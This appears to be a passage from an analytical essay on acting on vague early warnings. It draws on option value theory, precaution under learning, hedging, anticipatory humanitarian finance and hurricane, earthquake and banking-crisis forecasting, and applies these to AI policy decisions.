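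Waiting is now better only if a late response averts more than about 66% of the loss, compared with 46% before. If the decision maker could recover the whole cost, waiting would be better only if a late response worked better than an early one. Being able to recover part of the cost can even justify responding with no warning. At the prior of 10%, an immediate response loses 3 on average if none of the cost is recoverable and gains about 1.9 if half is, although waiting to see whether the early alarm sounds would be better still.

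The late signal also adds more value when some of the cost can be recovered. If the cost is sunk, having both signals is worth only 0.08 more than having the early signal alone. If half the cost is recoverable, having both is worth 1.37 more, almost entirely because people who have already responded can learn that they can stop.

In the worked example, a strict late test is more useful as a condition for lifting a precaution than for adopting one, which is a reason not to make precise evidence the trigger for action. But this result depends on the decision maker actually lifting the precaution. An official who would be embarrassed to reverse course, or a company that has already dismissed the staff working on a cancelled product, should use a recoverable share closer to zero.

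### Two opposite uses of option value

Economists call part of the gain from waiting quasi-option value. It is the gain from being able to learn about the future before deciding, if one has not yet taken an irreversible step. The term comes from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who published a paper in 1974 on decisions that nobody can undo, such as building on a wilderness. Claude Henry separately published work on such decisions the same year. In 1989 Michael Hanemann showed that quasi-option value is a conditional value of information, meaning the value of learning given that the choice is still open.

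Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, derive it for a tract of land that a planner can develop now, later or never. Let D be the future benefit of having developed the land and P the future benefit of having preserved it. Both are uncertain today. A planner who will learn nothing more has to choose the option that is better on average, and gets the larger of E[D] and E[P]. A planner who will learn the true values first can choose the better one in each case, and gets E[max(D, P)] on average. Quasi-option value is the difference,

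E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

which is never negative, because choosing after learning can't be worse on average than choosing before.

One partly hypothetical example is a mountainside in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. Breeders might use the plant to produce corn that does not need replanting every year. The expected future benefit is $3.1 billion from development and $0.8 billion from preservation, so a planner who looked only at averages would expect to develop the land eventually. But there is some chance that the wild plant will turn out to be worth more than the development. Preserving the land for now keeps open the option to find out, which is worth $0.33 billion. The planner should therefore develop now only if the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by at least $0.33 billion.

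The same reasoning can also support delaying an expensive response. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the land problem with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of investment. Their standard example is a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, and from next year the price will be either 300 or 100 forever, with both equally likely. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable.

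For a decision maker who has just heard an early alarm, the response is like the factory, because its cost is sunk, and the harm is like the development of the land, because nobody can undo it. The sunk cost is a reason to wait and the irreversible harm is a reason to act. Option value therefore doesn't support either side of an argument about AI policy until someone says which step is harder to undo. The worked example already includes both. The 12 is unrecoverable unless we say otherwise, and the fall in e from 90% to 20% represents the harm that delay makes unavoidable, so adding another allowance for irreversible harm would count it twice.

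*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) explains that the environmental and investment versions of option value are equivalent only in special cases, as Fisher conceded after first arguing that they were equivalent. The environmental version, quasi-option value, is the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without learning. The investment version, from Dixit and Pindyck, is the value of the best choice when waiting is possible minus the value of the best choice between investing now and never investing. In the widget example, quasi-option value is 227 and Dixit and Pindyck's value is 173.

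For a warning, the quasi-option value of waiting can be much larger than the Dixit-Pindyck value. After the early alarm, the quasi-option value is 1.4, but the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero because acting now is best even when waiting is allowed. If a late response averted half the loss, the values would be 7.2 and 0.7. The Dixit-Pindyck value measures how much the decision maker gains by being allowed to wait.

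Both theories usually assume that the evidence will arrive whatever the decision maker does first. Fisher and Hanemann state that learning about the wild plants depends on research and not on whether anyone develops the land. That assumption is less safe for AI, because some evidence about how a system fails may come only from people using it. Holding the system back would then also hold back the evidence. The decision maker might learn more from releasing it to a small group of users than from a full delay, but with some risk of harm.

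### Does expecting to learn more justify acting earlier?

Under the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against a threat of serious and irreversible damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, ask whether a society should take more precautions today if it expects scientists to learn more about the risk than if it does not.

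In their model, people consume a product in two periods, and it may turn out to be toxic. Society chooses consumption c₁ today and c₂ tomorrow to maximise

u(c₁) + E[ max E v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) ],

where the maximum is over c₂ and the inner average uses whatever scientists have learned by then. The functions u and v measure the utility of consumption in each period, x is the unknown harm per unit, and δ is the fraction of today's consumption that is still harmful tomorrow. Consuming less today is a precaution. The closest equivalent for AI is choosing how widely to deploy a system that may do lasting harm.

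Better information, in the sense of Blackwell's ranking of signals, spreads out the beliefs that society may hold tomorrow. Larry Epstein proved in 1980 that every improvement in information reduces consumption today if and only if the effect of an extra unit of consumption today on future welfare is a concave function of those beliefs. When the function is concave, spreading out the beliefs lowers its average, which makes consumption today less attractive. The condition is general, but it is hard to use because it is not obvious when it holds.

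Gollier and colleagues find a condition on people's attitude to risk. Let A = −v″/v′ be absolute risk aversion, which measures how much somebody dislikes a gamble. Let P = −v‴/v″ be absolute prudence, which measures how much more somebody saves when their future becomes less certain. The prospect of better information justifies more precaution today only if

P ≥ 2A.

The prospect of better information justifies holding back more now only if the urge to save against an uncertain future is at least twice as strong as the dislike of risk. Better information has two opposing effects. Society will be able to adapt to what it learns, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to hold back now. But its future consumption will also depend more on what it learns, and prudent people save against that uncertainty. Prudence has to be strong enough for the second effect to outweigh the first.

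The condition is simplest for people with constant relative risk aversion, a common assumption in economics. If that constant is γ, then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so P ≥ 2A when γ is at most 1. Somebody with γ = 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that either doubles or halves their consumption, and in the basic model the prospect of learning makes no difference to how cautious they should be. Expecting to learn more is a reason for extra caution only for people who would accept that coin toss, because a higher γ raises risk aversion proportionally more than it raises prudence.

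Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the historical gap between the returns on shares and on safe bonds would take a value of around 30. If γ is well above 1 for most people, then expecting better evidence about a danger is by itself a reason to take slightly fewer precautions now. Precautions may still be worth taking. In the worked example, which ignores risk aversion, responding to the early alarm is worth 6.5 even if no late signal ever comes.

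The condition P ≥ 2A is also not always sufficient. It is enough if the risk is small, if the harm can take only two values, or if the utility function v belongs to the family in which risk tolerance, 1/A, changes linearly with consumption. That family includes most of the utility functions economists normally use. For any function outside it, there is provably one situation in which better information calls for more precaution and another in which it calls for less. So the case for earlier precaution depends on the type of risk as well as on attitudes to risk.

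The case for precaution is stronger when harm is irreversible. The model represents irreversibility by requiring that later consumption, c₂, cannot be negative, so society can't remove the toxin faster than it decays. When the earlier conditions for precaution hold, this constraint also favors lower consumption today. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, the chance that the product is the more harmful of two types is 50% today, and scientists will eventually revise it to either 70% or 30%. Expecting this news, rather than none, cuts consumption today from 10 to 4 without the constraint and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With γ = 1, expecting news reduces consumption today only if the constraint applies. With γ = 2, the constraint and the prospect of learning have opposing effects, and more learning can raise or lower consumption today, depending on how much is learned.

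Their simulation leaves out precautions that are hard to undo, which can reverse the result. Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that a society that invests in pollution control, and then learns that the damage is low, can't immediately shed the equipment. When he required controls to be at least as large in the next period as in the current one, the prospect of learning no longer favoured early precaution. In AI policy, both releasing a model and regulating it could be hard to reverse. A developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them, and a government may struggle to repeal a licensing law after the threat that justified it has proved false.

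## What can be done on a vague warning, short of a full response?

So far, the worked example has included only one protective measure, a full response that costs 12. A decision maker who hears an early alarm can often hedge instead, which means taking a partial, cheaper action that makes a later full response faster or more effective. For example, an AI company might write and rehearse a plan for restricting access to its next model, and a government might stock protective equipment before it knows whether a dangerous pathogen is coming.

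Hedging differs from waiting because it changes what the decision maker can do when better evidence arrives. It also differs from responding early and cancelling later, because most of the cost comes only if the late warning arrives.

### Adding a hedge to the worked example

Suppose that a hedge costs 4 and lets a late response avert 80% of the loss instead of 20%. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example, and we again assume that the two signals err independently. The decision maker pays 4 whenever the early alarm sounds, and another 12 for the full response only if the late alarm follows.

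Out of 1,000 cases, the early alarm sounds in 340, so hedging costs 1,360. The late alarm follows in about 72 of those, and the threat is real in 66.5 of the 72. Responding costs 863 and averts losses of 5,320. When only the late alarm sounds, responding without a hedge is still slightly worthwhile and adds 77. The net gain is 3,174, or 3.17 per case.

That is better than responding fully to the early alarm, which is worth 2.30 if the decision maker can also fall back on the late signal. Always hedging, without waiting for a warning, is worth 2.24, and relying on the late signal alone is worth 0.54.

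Hedging gives somewhat less protection than responding fully to the early alarm, but it wastes much less. Across 1,000 cases, the full response averts 6,300 and the hedge averts 5,320. The full response spends 3,240 on false early alarms, while the hedge spends about 1,145.

### Three price ranges

A hedge is useful only if the threat is real and the late alarm catches it. In that case it averts an extra 60, so its value over simply waiting is

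60 × (probability that the threat is real and the late alarm will sound).

That probability is 19.6% after an early alarm and 4.3% after early silence. The hedge is therefore worth about 11.7 after an alarm and 2.6 after silence. If it costs less than 2.6, it is worth buying even after silence, so the decision maker need not wait for a warning.

If the hedge costs more than 2.6, it is justified only after an alarm. After an early alarm, a full response is worth 6.5, while hedging and responding later is worth 13.1 minus the cost of the hedge. The hedge is therefore better up to a cost of about 6.6, above which an immediate full response is better.

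| Cost of the hedge | Hedge without waiting for a warning | Hedge on the early alarm | Respond fully on the early alarm | What the early warning adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.24 | 3.85 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 3.17 | 2.30 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 2.49 | 2.30 | 1.95 |
| 8 | −1.76 | 1.81 | 2.30 | 1.75 |

The last column compares the best policy that uses the early signal with the best policy that does not. The early warning adds nothing when the hedge costs little. It adds the most, about 2.05, when the hedge costs 5.7, because at that cost a decision maker without the early signal would be indifferent between hedging and not hedging.

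A vague warning matters most for decisions about moderately burdensome precautions. Advocates of an easy precaution sometimes spend years arguing about how strong the warning signs are, even though it would be worth taking without any.

Hedging also makes a vague warning useful against less likely threats. A full response to the early alarm is worthwhile only if the prior is above about 6.2%, but a hedge that costs 4 is worthwhile down to about 2.9%. Two people who put the prior at 3% and 12% could therefore agree to hedge when the alarm sounds, although the one at 3% would expect almost no net benefit.

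Hedging also does well in the four futures used earlier for robust decision making. If it raises the late response to 80% in all four, hedging on the early alarm has a largest regret of about 0.65, compared with 2.7 for responding fully.

These results rest on two assumptions that could easily fail. A hedge that costs 4 is better than a full early response only if it raises the late response to at least 67%. The late signal also has to catch at least 77% of real threats, because a hedge does nothing without a follow-up. The assumed hit rate of 95% may be optimistic for tests of AI models.

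Improving late tests is worth more to a decision maker who has hedged. Making the late signal perfect adds 0.47 with the hedge available, compared with 0.16 without it.

### Ready, set, go

Humanitarian agencies have used staged responses to uncertain forecasts for longer than AI companies have. In forecast-based finance, also called anticipatory action, an agency agrees in advance which forecast will trigger funding and what the money will pay for. This is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated event is observed.

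The Red Cross provided an early example in West Africa in 2008. Floods there had killed more than 300 people the year before and caught relief agencies largely off guard. That May, seasonal forecasts gave a raised chance of above-normal rain from June to September. Such forecasts cover large areas and can't show where or when a flood will happen. According to Braman, van Aalst and colleagues in *Climate forecasts in disaster management*, the Red Cross trained team leaders and arranged their visas and medical insurance in advance. It also moved blankets, tents and cholera kits to Accra, Dakar and Yaoundé, because supplies from its Dubai depot usually took two to three weeks to arrive.

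Relief reached flood victims within days instead of weeks. The evidence comes mainly from interviews with disaster managers, in an evaluation that the Red Cross regional office itself commissioned. The evaluation compares the response with earlier years rather than with similar places that did not prepare, and the floods differed from year to year, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the forecast.

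A hedge takes time to put in place, so it can be ready too late even when it starts on an early warning. The office appealed for money in July, but donors had no way to pay for preparation based on a forecast, so the office drew on an internal emergency fund. The first blankets reached the warehouses in August or September, and the cholera kits arrived only in late September, near the end of the rainy season. The stocks were too small, and the office had to appeal again.

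Braman and colleagues call such steps "no-regrets" actions because volunteers' training and durable supplies remain useful in later disasters even if this year's flood never comes. In the worked example, a hedge that costs 4 but is worth 2 for other purposes has a net cost of 2, so the decision maker should buy it without waiting for the alarm.

The Red Cross waited for a forecast because poor countries can't afford to stay highly prepared for every kind of disaster all the time, and the forecast helped managers choose where to spend a small budget. An AI company or government with dozens of possible dangers to prepare for could use vague warnings the same way, even if each hedge would be worth buying on its own.

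A more formal system now operates in pilot districts of Mozambique. *Ready, Set & Go! An anticipatory action system against droughts* (Guimarães Nobre, Towner and colleagues, 2024) describes its three steps. A seasonal forecast with a long lead time can trigger a readiness alert ("ready"), and agencies prepare. If a later forecast confirms it, the system issues an activation alert ("set"), which commits the agencies to act, and they then begin work on the ground ("go").

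The researchers compared this double confirmation with three simpler triggers and found that it had higher hit rates, longer lead times and fewer false alarms. They judged it usable against severe droughts in 76% of Mozambique's districts on average, and in 87% if agencies concentrated on the first part of the rainy season. These figures measure how well the trigger predicts low rainfall, not whether households were better off. Guimarães Nobre and colleagues describe the evidence of benefits as fairly new and limited. It comes mainly from pilots elsewhere in which people who received help reported better harvests and less hunger.

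There are also few records of actual use. A review by the IFRC, the international Red Cross federation, found five activations of its simplified early action plans by June 2025. The expected hazard occurred in three of them: a cold wave in Kazakhstan, floods in Nigeria and a heatwave in Greece. In two of those three, the agencies activated the plan much closer to the event than intended and missed chances to protect people. Five cases are too few to estimate a false-alarm share, but they show that a staged plan can fail because agencies act late, as well as because forecasts are wrong.

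Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, surveyed 28 practitioners and interviewed six about these schemes. They describe an "anticipation gap", where a protective measure needs more time than a sufficiently confident forecast allows. An agency can close the gap by acting faster, accepting a less confident forecast, or improving the forecast. Tropical cyclones mostly fell into the gap until agencies recently sped up their procedures enough to create a short window for action.

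Thompson and Gibbins suggest graded triggers as one way to use less confident forecasts. At low confidence, staff might reread the plan and check who is available, and at high confidence they might set up shelters or evacuate an area. Each step has a different cost, so the cost-loss rule gives each its own threshold. But more thresholds make a scheme harder to explain. One interviewee reported that institutions preferred fewer triggers covering more actions, and the two expect simplicity to outweigh the gain from grading in new schemes.

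### Small steps that build later ability

Firms deciding when to adopt AI face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. The firm wants to profit from AI, not protect itself from it, but the pilot works much like a hedge because it costs a little now and makes a later commitment more valuable.

The firm's gain from using AI depends on its own ability to use the technology, k, and on how good the technology is, m. Full deployment costs I, so next year it is worth A × k × m − I, where A measures the importance of the task. The firm can decline to deploy if that figure is negative. A pilot costs p and raises the firm's ability from k to k + ℓ. It is better than waiting if and only if

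p ≤ δ × E[ max(A(k + ℓ)m − I, 0) − max(Akm − I, 0) ],

where δ discounts next year's gains. The right-hand side is the average improvement in next year's decision, so the pilot has to build ability that is worth more than it costs.

With Tewari's illustrative numbers, today's technology has m = 1. A firm that waits should deploy next year only if m has reached 2.5, and a pilot lowers that threshold to about 1.67. If the firm expects m to reach 1.8, and a system installed today could absorb only a fifth of the improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If the firm instead expects m to reach only 1.4, the pilot is worth −0.103 and waiting is better.

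Greater uncertainty about m, with the same average, raises the value of both the pilot and waiting, so uncertainty alone is no reason to prefer the pilot. The pilot has to produce something of lasting use. Tewari argues that a polished demonstration tied to one model leaves very little, while knowing how to measure the system's failures remains useful when the model changes. A hedge against AI risk should probably meet the same test, since a safeguard designed around one model may be useless for its successor.

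The model is theoretical, and its numbers are not empirical estimates. It treats the ability gained from a pilot as certain, though people often learn less from real pilots than planned. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, but this doesn't affect whether the condition for choosing a pilot follows from the model's assumptions. How often real pilots meet that condition is an open question.

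### Steps for every timeline and steps that wait for a trigger

RAND researchers have sorted AI policies in a way that resembles the price ranges above. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is about how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Large language models drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers directed and checked it.

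Technical expertise in government, forums for international coordination and the capacity to test AI systems would be useful whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050. Other strategies make sense only on some timelines, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements if AGI is coming soon, or waiting to see how workers are affected if it is not.

When a policy depends on timing, its trigger should match the type of harm. Security measures should respond to what a model can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for observed job losses, but a government needs years to build the systems that would deliver it. It can build those systems early as a hedge and leave the full response, paying the benefits, until the losses appear.

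A measure that is useful on every timeline may still not be worth its cost on all of them. The hedge in the worked example improves a late response whenever the threat is real, but at a price of 6 it isn't worth buying before an alarm. Sarma and colleagues do not put prices on their investments, so we can't tell from their list which ones fall in the cheapest range. Testing capacity plausibly does, since governments would use it for many purposes, but that is a judgement about cost.

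They would also use indicators to reopen a decision, and they warn against letting them set off a response automatically. For example, they suggest that planners revise assumptions of a long timeline if AI systems can independently complete software projects that take several weeks. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute what it means when a system crosses one. AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

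Forecast-based finance relies on the automatic release that the RAND researchers distrust. Its designers have decades of rainfall records, which show that a drought severe enough to count in the Mozambique system happens about once every six or seven years. Where no such record exists, as for AI milestones, a committee can decide instead. Thompson and Gibbins describe a humanitarian fund run this way, the Start Fund, which has released money in anticipation of a disease outbreak and of a surge in migration. A weather-style trigger could not have covered either. A committee may be slower and less consistent than a fixed rule.

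The choice between an automatic trigger and a committee could depend on how much a false alarm would waste. In the worked example, an automatic trigger that fires wrongly wastes 4 if it starts a hedge and 12 if it starts a full response. An automatic rule is therefore easier to defend for the hedge, and a committee could still decide on the full response.

### How a hedge can go wrong

Hedges are easy to start partly because they look cheap, but they can cost much more than planned. A temporary team acquires a budget and staff who want to keep it. If a hedge planned to cost 4 continues for a second period at the same price, it costs 8. Hedging on the early alarm is then worth 1.81, less than the 2.30 from a full response, assuming the full response does not also run longer than planned.

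Both the humanitarian and the business literature recommend deciding in advance when to stop. Tewari suggests naming the observation that would turn a pilot into full deployment and the one that would end it, since a pilot with neither can become a recurring cost. Some practitioners told Thompson and Gibbins that they would have liked a way to withdraw a trigger when the forecast changed. An agency that reacts to every new forecast could keep switching between acting and withdrawing, so the withdrawal rule needs some care.

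Some of a hedge's costs fall on people outside the organisation that adopts it. Sarma and colleagues note that early rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can discourage research, a loss nobody can count. Someone who puts a hedge's cost at 4 should therefore check whether outsiders bear another 4. Sarma and colleagues also observe that, if nobody sets a limit, comparing modest precautions with a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending.

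A hedge can also make the full response harder to pass later. Legislators who have already voted for a modest measure may be harder to persuade a second time, which would raise the cost of the late response. In the worked example, that cost could rise from 12 to about 24 before hedging became worse than a full early response. The late response is needed in only about 7% of cases, so raising its cost has a limited effect.

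It would matter much more if people treated the hedge as if it had dealt with the threat, and then did nothing when the late alarm sounded. Hedging on the early alarm is better than a full early response only if the chance of responding to the late alarm is above about 80%. Below about 41%, hedging is worse than not hedging and relying on the late signal. These figures assume that hedging causes the complacency, so a decision maker who had not hedged would still respond.

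The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre makes the same point about floods. Trained local teams can hand out water purification tablets before a disaster, but agencies still have to respond if the disaster exceeds what they prepared for. Counts of activity can make preparations look more complete than they are. The IFRC reports that its simplified plans had reached at least 176,736 people by June 2025, including 108,217 it had informed through warnings on social media. An AI company could similarly report how many staff had rehearsed its emergency plan even if it had not decided who is allowed to stop a release.

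## What have storm, earthquake and banking forecasters learned about trading accuracy for time?

Anyone who writes a staged plan has to decide how strong a warning must be before it triggers each step. Hurricane officials, seismologists and banking economists face the same decision, and researchers in all three fields have measured how much warning time forecasters lose by requiring more accuracy.

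### Hurricanes

Officials typically have to decide on an evacuation 48 to 72 hours before a hurricane would arrive, when nobody knows exactly where it will land. According to Kim and Bickel, the US National Hurricane Center's forecast maps in 2007 used circles that each had a two-thirds chance of containing the storm's centre. The radius was 326 nautical miles five days ahead, 179 at 72 hours, 124 at 48 hours and 39 at 12 hours. Waiting from 72 hours to 48 cuts the area of uncertainty by about half.

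*Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) used a model of storm movement built from historical tracks to estimate how often evacuations would be false alarms. If officials want at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that does strike, then with typical evacuation times at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places over 90%. At 76%, about one evacuation in four is followed by a strike, and at 90%, one in ten.

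These percentages are false-alarm shares, so the cost-loss rule applies to them directly. If 24% of evacuations prove necessary, evacuating is worthwhile on average when it costs less than 24% of the loss it averts. But to catch nine strikes out of ten, officials also have to evacuate for storms with less than a 24% chance of striking, and those evacuations are worthwhile only if they cost an even smaller share of the loss.

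An earlier calculation by Regnier and Harr looks much more encouraging. With 24 hours of lead time, officials who evacuate for 90% of strikes also evacuate unnecessarily for 36% of threatening storms at Norfolk and 48% at Miami. Part of the difference comes from the shorter lead time, but the percentages also measure different things. Regnier and Harr divide the false alarms by all threatening storms, including those for which nobody evacuates. If, for illustration, one threatening storm in ten struck, 100 such storms at Norfolk would lead to 9 necessary evacuations and 36 false alarms, so 80% of evacuations would be false alarms.

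Regnier also estimated in 2008 that if major population centres could be evacuated faster, so that officials could decide 48 hours ahead instead of 72, the savings in evacuation costs could average hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with large differences between places. Kim and Bickel note that the estimate assumes officials evacuate 460 miles of coastline.

It is less clear which hours of lead time are worth cutting. In Regnier and Harr's model, shortening lead times longer than about 40 hours hardly reduces false alarms, and New Orleans gains most by going from 24 hours to 18. But when Regnier later examined the hurricane centre's forecasts from 2014 to 2018, she found the gain of more than 10% per six hours, mentioned earlier, at lead times of 48 to 72 hours in some regions. The older model used only the paths of past storms, and Regnier and Harr say it has very low skill. The later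 result is probably the better guide because it comes from the forecasts officials receive.

Forecasters can also use an improvement in accuracy to warn earlier. Masters (2010), in *NHC increases hurricane forecast lead times*, reported that the hurricane centre would issue warnings 36 hours ahead instead of 24 because its track forecasts had improved by over 50% in twenty years. If errors had halved at every lead time, a 36-hour forecast would be more accurate than a 24-hour forecast had been two decades before, and coastal residents could get 12 more hours of warning without more false alarms than there were then.

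US tornado forecasters seem to have traded time for accuracy instead. According to Forbes' *Why one-hour lead time may be 'too much' for a tornado warning*, the average lead time was 13–15 minutes between 2005 and 2011 but later fell to about nine, possibly because of a strong emphasis on reducing false alarms. That change may have helped people who can reach a shelter in five minutes but hurt those who need twelve.

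No single balance between accuracy and time can suit everyone, because the stakes differ so much between users. *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (Calvo) describes a study of US military bases that took into account injuries, evacuations and the long-term cost of forecast errors. The study estimated that forecasts saved about $200,000 a storm at smaller bases and more than $70 million at larger ones.

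### Earthquakes

Earthquake early-warning systems detect earthquakes that have already begun rather than predicting them. An alert can reach people before the strong shaking does because it travels faster than seismic waves. But small and large earthquakes start in the same way, so the system has to track an earthquake as it grows before it can estimate how bad the shaking will be.

Minson, Meier and colleagues calculated the longest warning that physics allows in *The limits of earthquake early warning* (2018). They assumed a system with no delays that can always measure how large the earthquake has become. For a given level of shaking, they worked out how large an earthquake must be to cause it at the user's distance, and how soon the system could determine that the earthquake would get that large. The warning time is the time between that moment and the arrival of the strong waves, which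 travel at about 3.5 km per second.

Seismologists measure shaking as a percentage of the acceleration of gravity, g. Light shaking is about 2%g and very strong shaking about 20%g. Someone 100 km away who wants an alert for 2%g has to wait about 4 seconds for the system to recognise an earthquake of magnitude 6.7. The waves take about 29 seconds to arrive, which leaves about 25 seconds of warning. Someone 65 km away who wants an alert only for 10%g has to wait about 18 seconds, until the system can tell that a magnitude 8 earthquake is developing. The waves arrive after 18 to 19 seconds, so the alert gives almost no warning.

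Minson and colleagues also simulated a magnitude 8 earthquake that begins off the coast of northern California and ruptures south towards San Francisco. This is about the best case for early warning, because the earthquake begins far from the city.

| Alert when expected shaking in San Francisco reaches | Seconds since the earthquake began | Magnitude so far | Warning before that level of shaking |
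|---|---|---|---|
| 2%g | 20 | 7.0 | 48 seconds |
| 5%g | 38 | 7.4 | 33 seconds |
| 10%g | 54 | 7.6 | 19 seconds |
| 20%g | 67 | 7.7 | 8 seconds |

A user who fears only very strong shaking gains even more from a low threshold than the last column suggests. Shaking of 20%g arrives about 75 seconds after the earthquake begins, so an alert at 2%g gives about 55 seconds of warning. If the alert takes 2 seconds to send and the user needs 3 seconds to act, the 8-second warning leaves only 3 seconds to spare.

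Alerting at 2%g gives a longer warning, but most of those alerts will prove unnecessary because, when one goes out, the earthquake is more likely to stop growing than to reach magnitude 8.

Watching an earthquake for longer also can't remove all the uncertainty. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, imagined a system that knows an earthquake's final size and location the moment it begins. Even then, the shaking at any one place typically differs from the expected value by a factor of about two. They simulated 10 million earthquakes across California for a user who suffers damage at 20%g and gets an alert whenever the expected shaking exceeds that level. Excluding cases where the system correctly sent no alert, 63% of outcomes were missed alerts, 25% were correct alerts and 12% were false alerts. The system therefore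 warned of only about 28% of the damaging shaking.

The misses come from the large number of smaller earthquakes. Each step down in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times as common but only halves the shaking. Many earthquakes are therefore always expected to fall just short of the damage level, and a small fraction of them shake the ground harder than expected. Setting the alert level well below the damage level catches many of these but also causes more false alerts.

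Whether that price is worth paying depends on the user. *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning*, a review of the field, describes a measure from Minson and colleagues of how much an alert system cuts a user's costs:

cost reduction = (1 − (1 + a)/r) / (1 + m).

Here a is the number of false alerts per correct alert, and m is the number of missed ones. The user's tolerance for false alerts, r, equals the damage divided by the cost of acting. The measure is a version of the cost-loss rule that assumes timely action prevents all the damage.

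In the 2019 results for 20%g, the strict setting gave 0.48 false alerts (a) and 2.52 misses (m) for each correct alert. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lower alert level gave nine false alerts for each correct one but missed only one damaging earthquake for every ten it caught. For a user whose damage would cost 100 times as much as acting, the strict setting cuts costs by 28% and the lower one by 82%. If the damage would cost only ten times as much, the strict setting cuts costs by 24% and the lower one saves nothing. The lower setting saves more when the damage would cost more than about 14 times as much as acting.

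Many protective actions cause little enough disruption to meet that condition easily. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning! New Study Examines Safety Potentials and Limits* (2018) suggests dropping to the floor and taking cover, slowing trains, putting down saws or chemicals, and backing away from warehouse racks. A train operator can resume normal service within minutes if the earthquake stays small. A factory that ruins a day's production whenever it stops its machines might choose a higher threshold or not use the alerts at all.

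Real systems do worse than these imaginary ones and can fail on the largest earthquakes. During the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake in 2011, the Japanese system's estimate stopped rising near magnitude 8 because it used a limited range of wave frequencies. Minson and colleagues (2018) add that systems which predict shaking directly, without first estimating magnitude, might give earlier warning of strong shaking, but nobody had yet analysed their timing.

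### Banking crises

Bank regulators work with far longer lead times and far fewer events. They can require banks to hold more capital while a credit boom builds, so banks can absorb losses if the boom ends in a crisis. To do so, they need an indicator that distinguishes dangerous booms from harmless ones.

Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, judge indicators by what a regulator needs from them. Their earlier draft, *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (2012), covers 27 economies from the early 1980s and 25 crises. It compares four indicators, and two of them do best:

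- The credit-to-GDP gap is the difference between a country's ratio of credit to national income and the long-term trend of that ratio.
- The debt service ratio is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and compulsory repayments.

Banking forecasters score an indicator by plotting its hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and measuring the area under the curve. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The score equals the chance that the indicator is higher before a randomly chosen crisis than at a randomly chosen calm time. In the worked example, the early signal would score 0.70 and the late signal about 0.97.

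In the 2012 draft, the credit gap and the debt service ratio both score very close to 1, but at different times. The debt service ratio is extremely precise in the last four quarters before a crisis and gets steadily worse at longer horizons. The credit gap performs consistently well as much as five years ahead. The gap between property prices and their trend does worse, as it is most useful two to three years before a crisis and deteriorates quickly after that. Output growth is unreliable throughout.

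The debt service ratio therefore performs best when little time is left to act on it. Under Basel III, banks have a year to comply with an increase in required capital. Regulators also receive data late and usually watch a trend for some time before they act. Drehmann and Juselius conclude that a signal should arrive at least one and a half to two years ahead to be effective, though they use a minimum of one year in their tests. A precise signal six months ahead could still help a regulator choose faster measures.

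They also argue that a warning can come too early. Booms are popular, and people profiting from one can always claim that this time is different. If regulators intervene more than about five years before a crisis, political pressure may weaken the measures before they are needed. The worked example leaves this out because it assumes that a longer lead time can only make a response more effective. An indicator that keeps switching between alarm and calm is also worse than a steady one, because regulators change policy gradually and would get conflicting advice about whether to continue.

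Their model of the regulator's choice gives a rule for setting the threshold, which the worked example took as fixed. The regulator should keep lowering the threshold as long as the rise in the hit rate, divided by the rise in the false-alarm rate, is greater than the minimum likelihood ratio for an alarm worth acting on. In the worked example, that minimum was 1.4 for an early response and 13.5 for a late one. The early alarm should therefore be much more sensitive, because an extra percentage point of false alarms is acceptable if it catches at least 1.4 points more of the real threats, compared with 13.5 points more for the late alarm.

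Regulators rarely know the costs that go into this rule. Drehmann found in a separate simulation that plausible costs can justify almost any attitude, from caring only about missed crises to caring only about false alarms. He and Juselius therefore score indicators across all thresholds instead of picking one.

The near-perfect scores should be treated with some scepticism. The credit gap and the property-price gap were included in the comparison because earlier research had found that they worked, so they were tested partly on the same history that led to their selection. Some of the 25 crises were also part of the 2007–09 global crisis, so they don't amount to 25 independent tests. Even if they did, an indicator that caught 20 of 25 could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

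An indicator with a score near 1 can also give mostly false alarms. Twenty-five crises in 27 economies over about 30 years is roughly a 3% chance per country per year. Suppose an indicator of crises in the coming year had a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which are hypothetical and optimistic numbers. About 77% of its alarms would be false, almost the same share as for hurricane evacuations.

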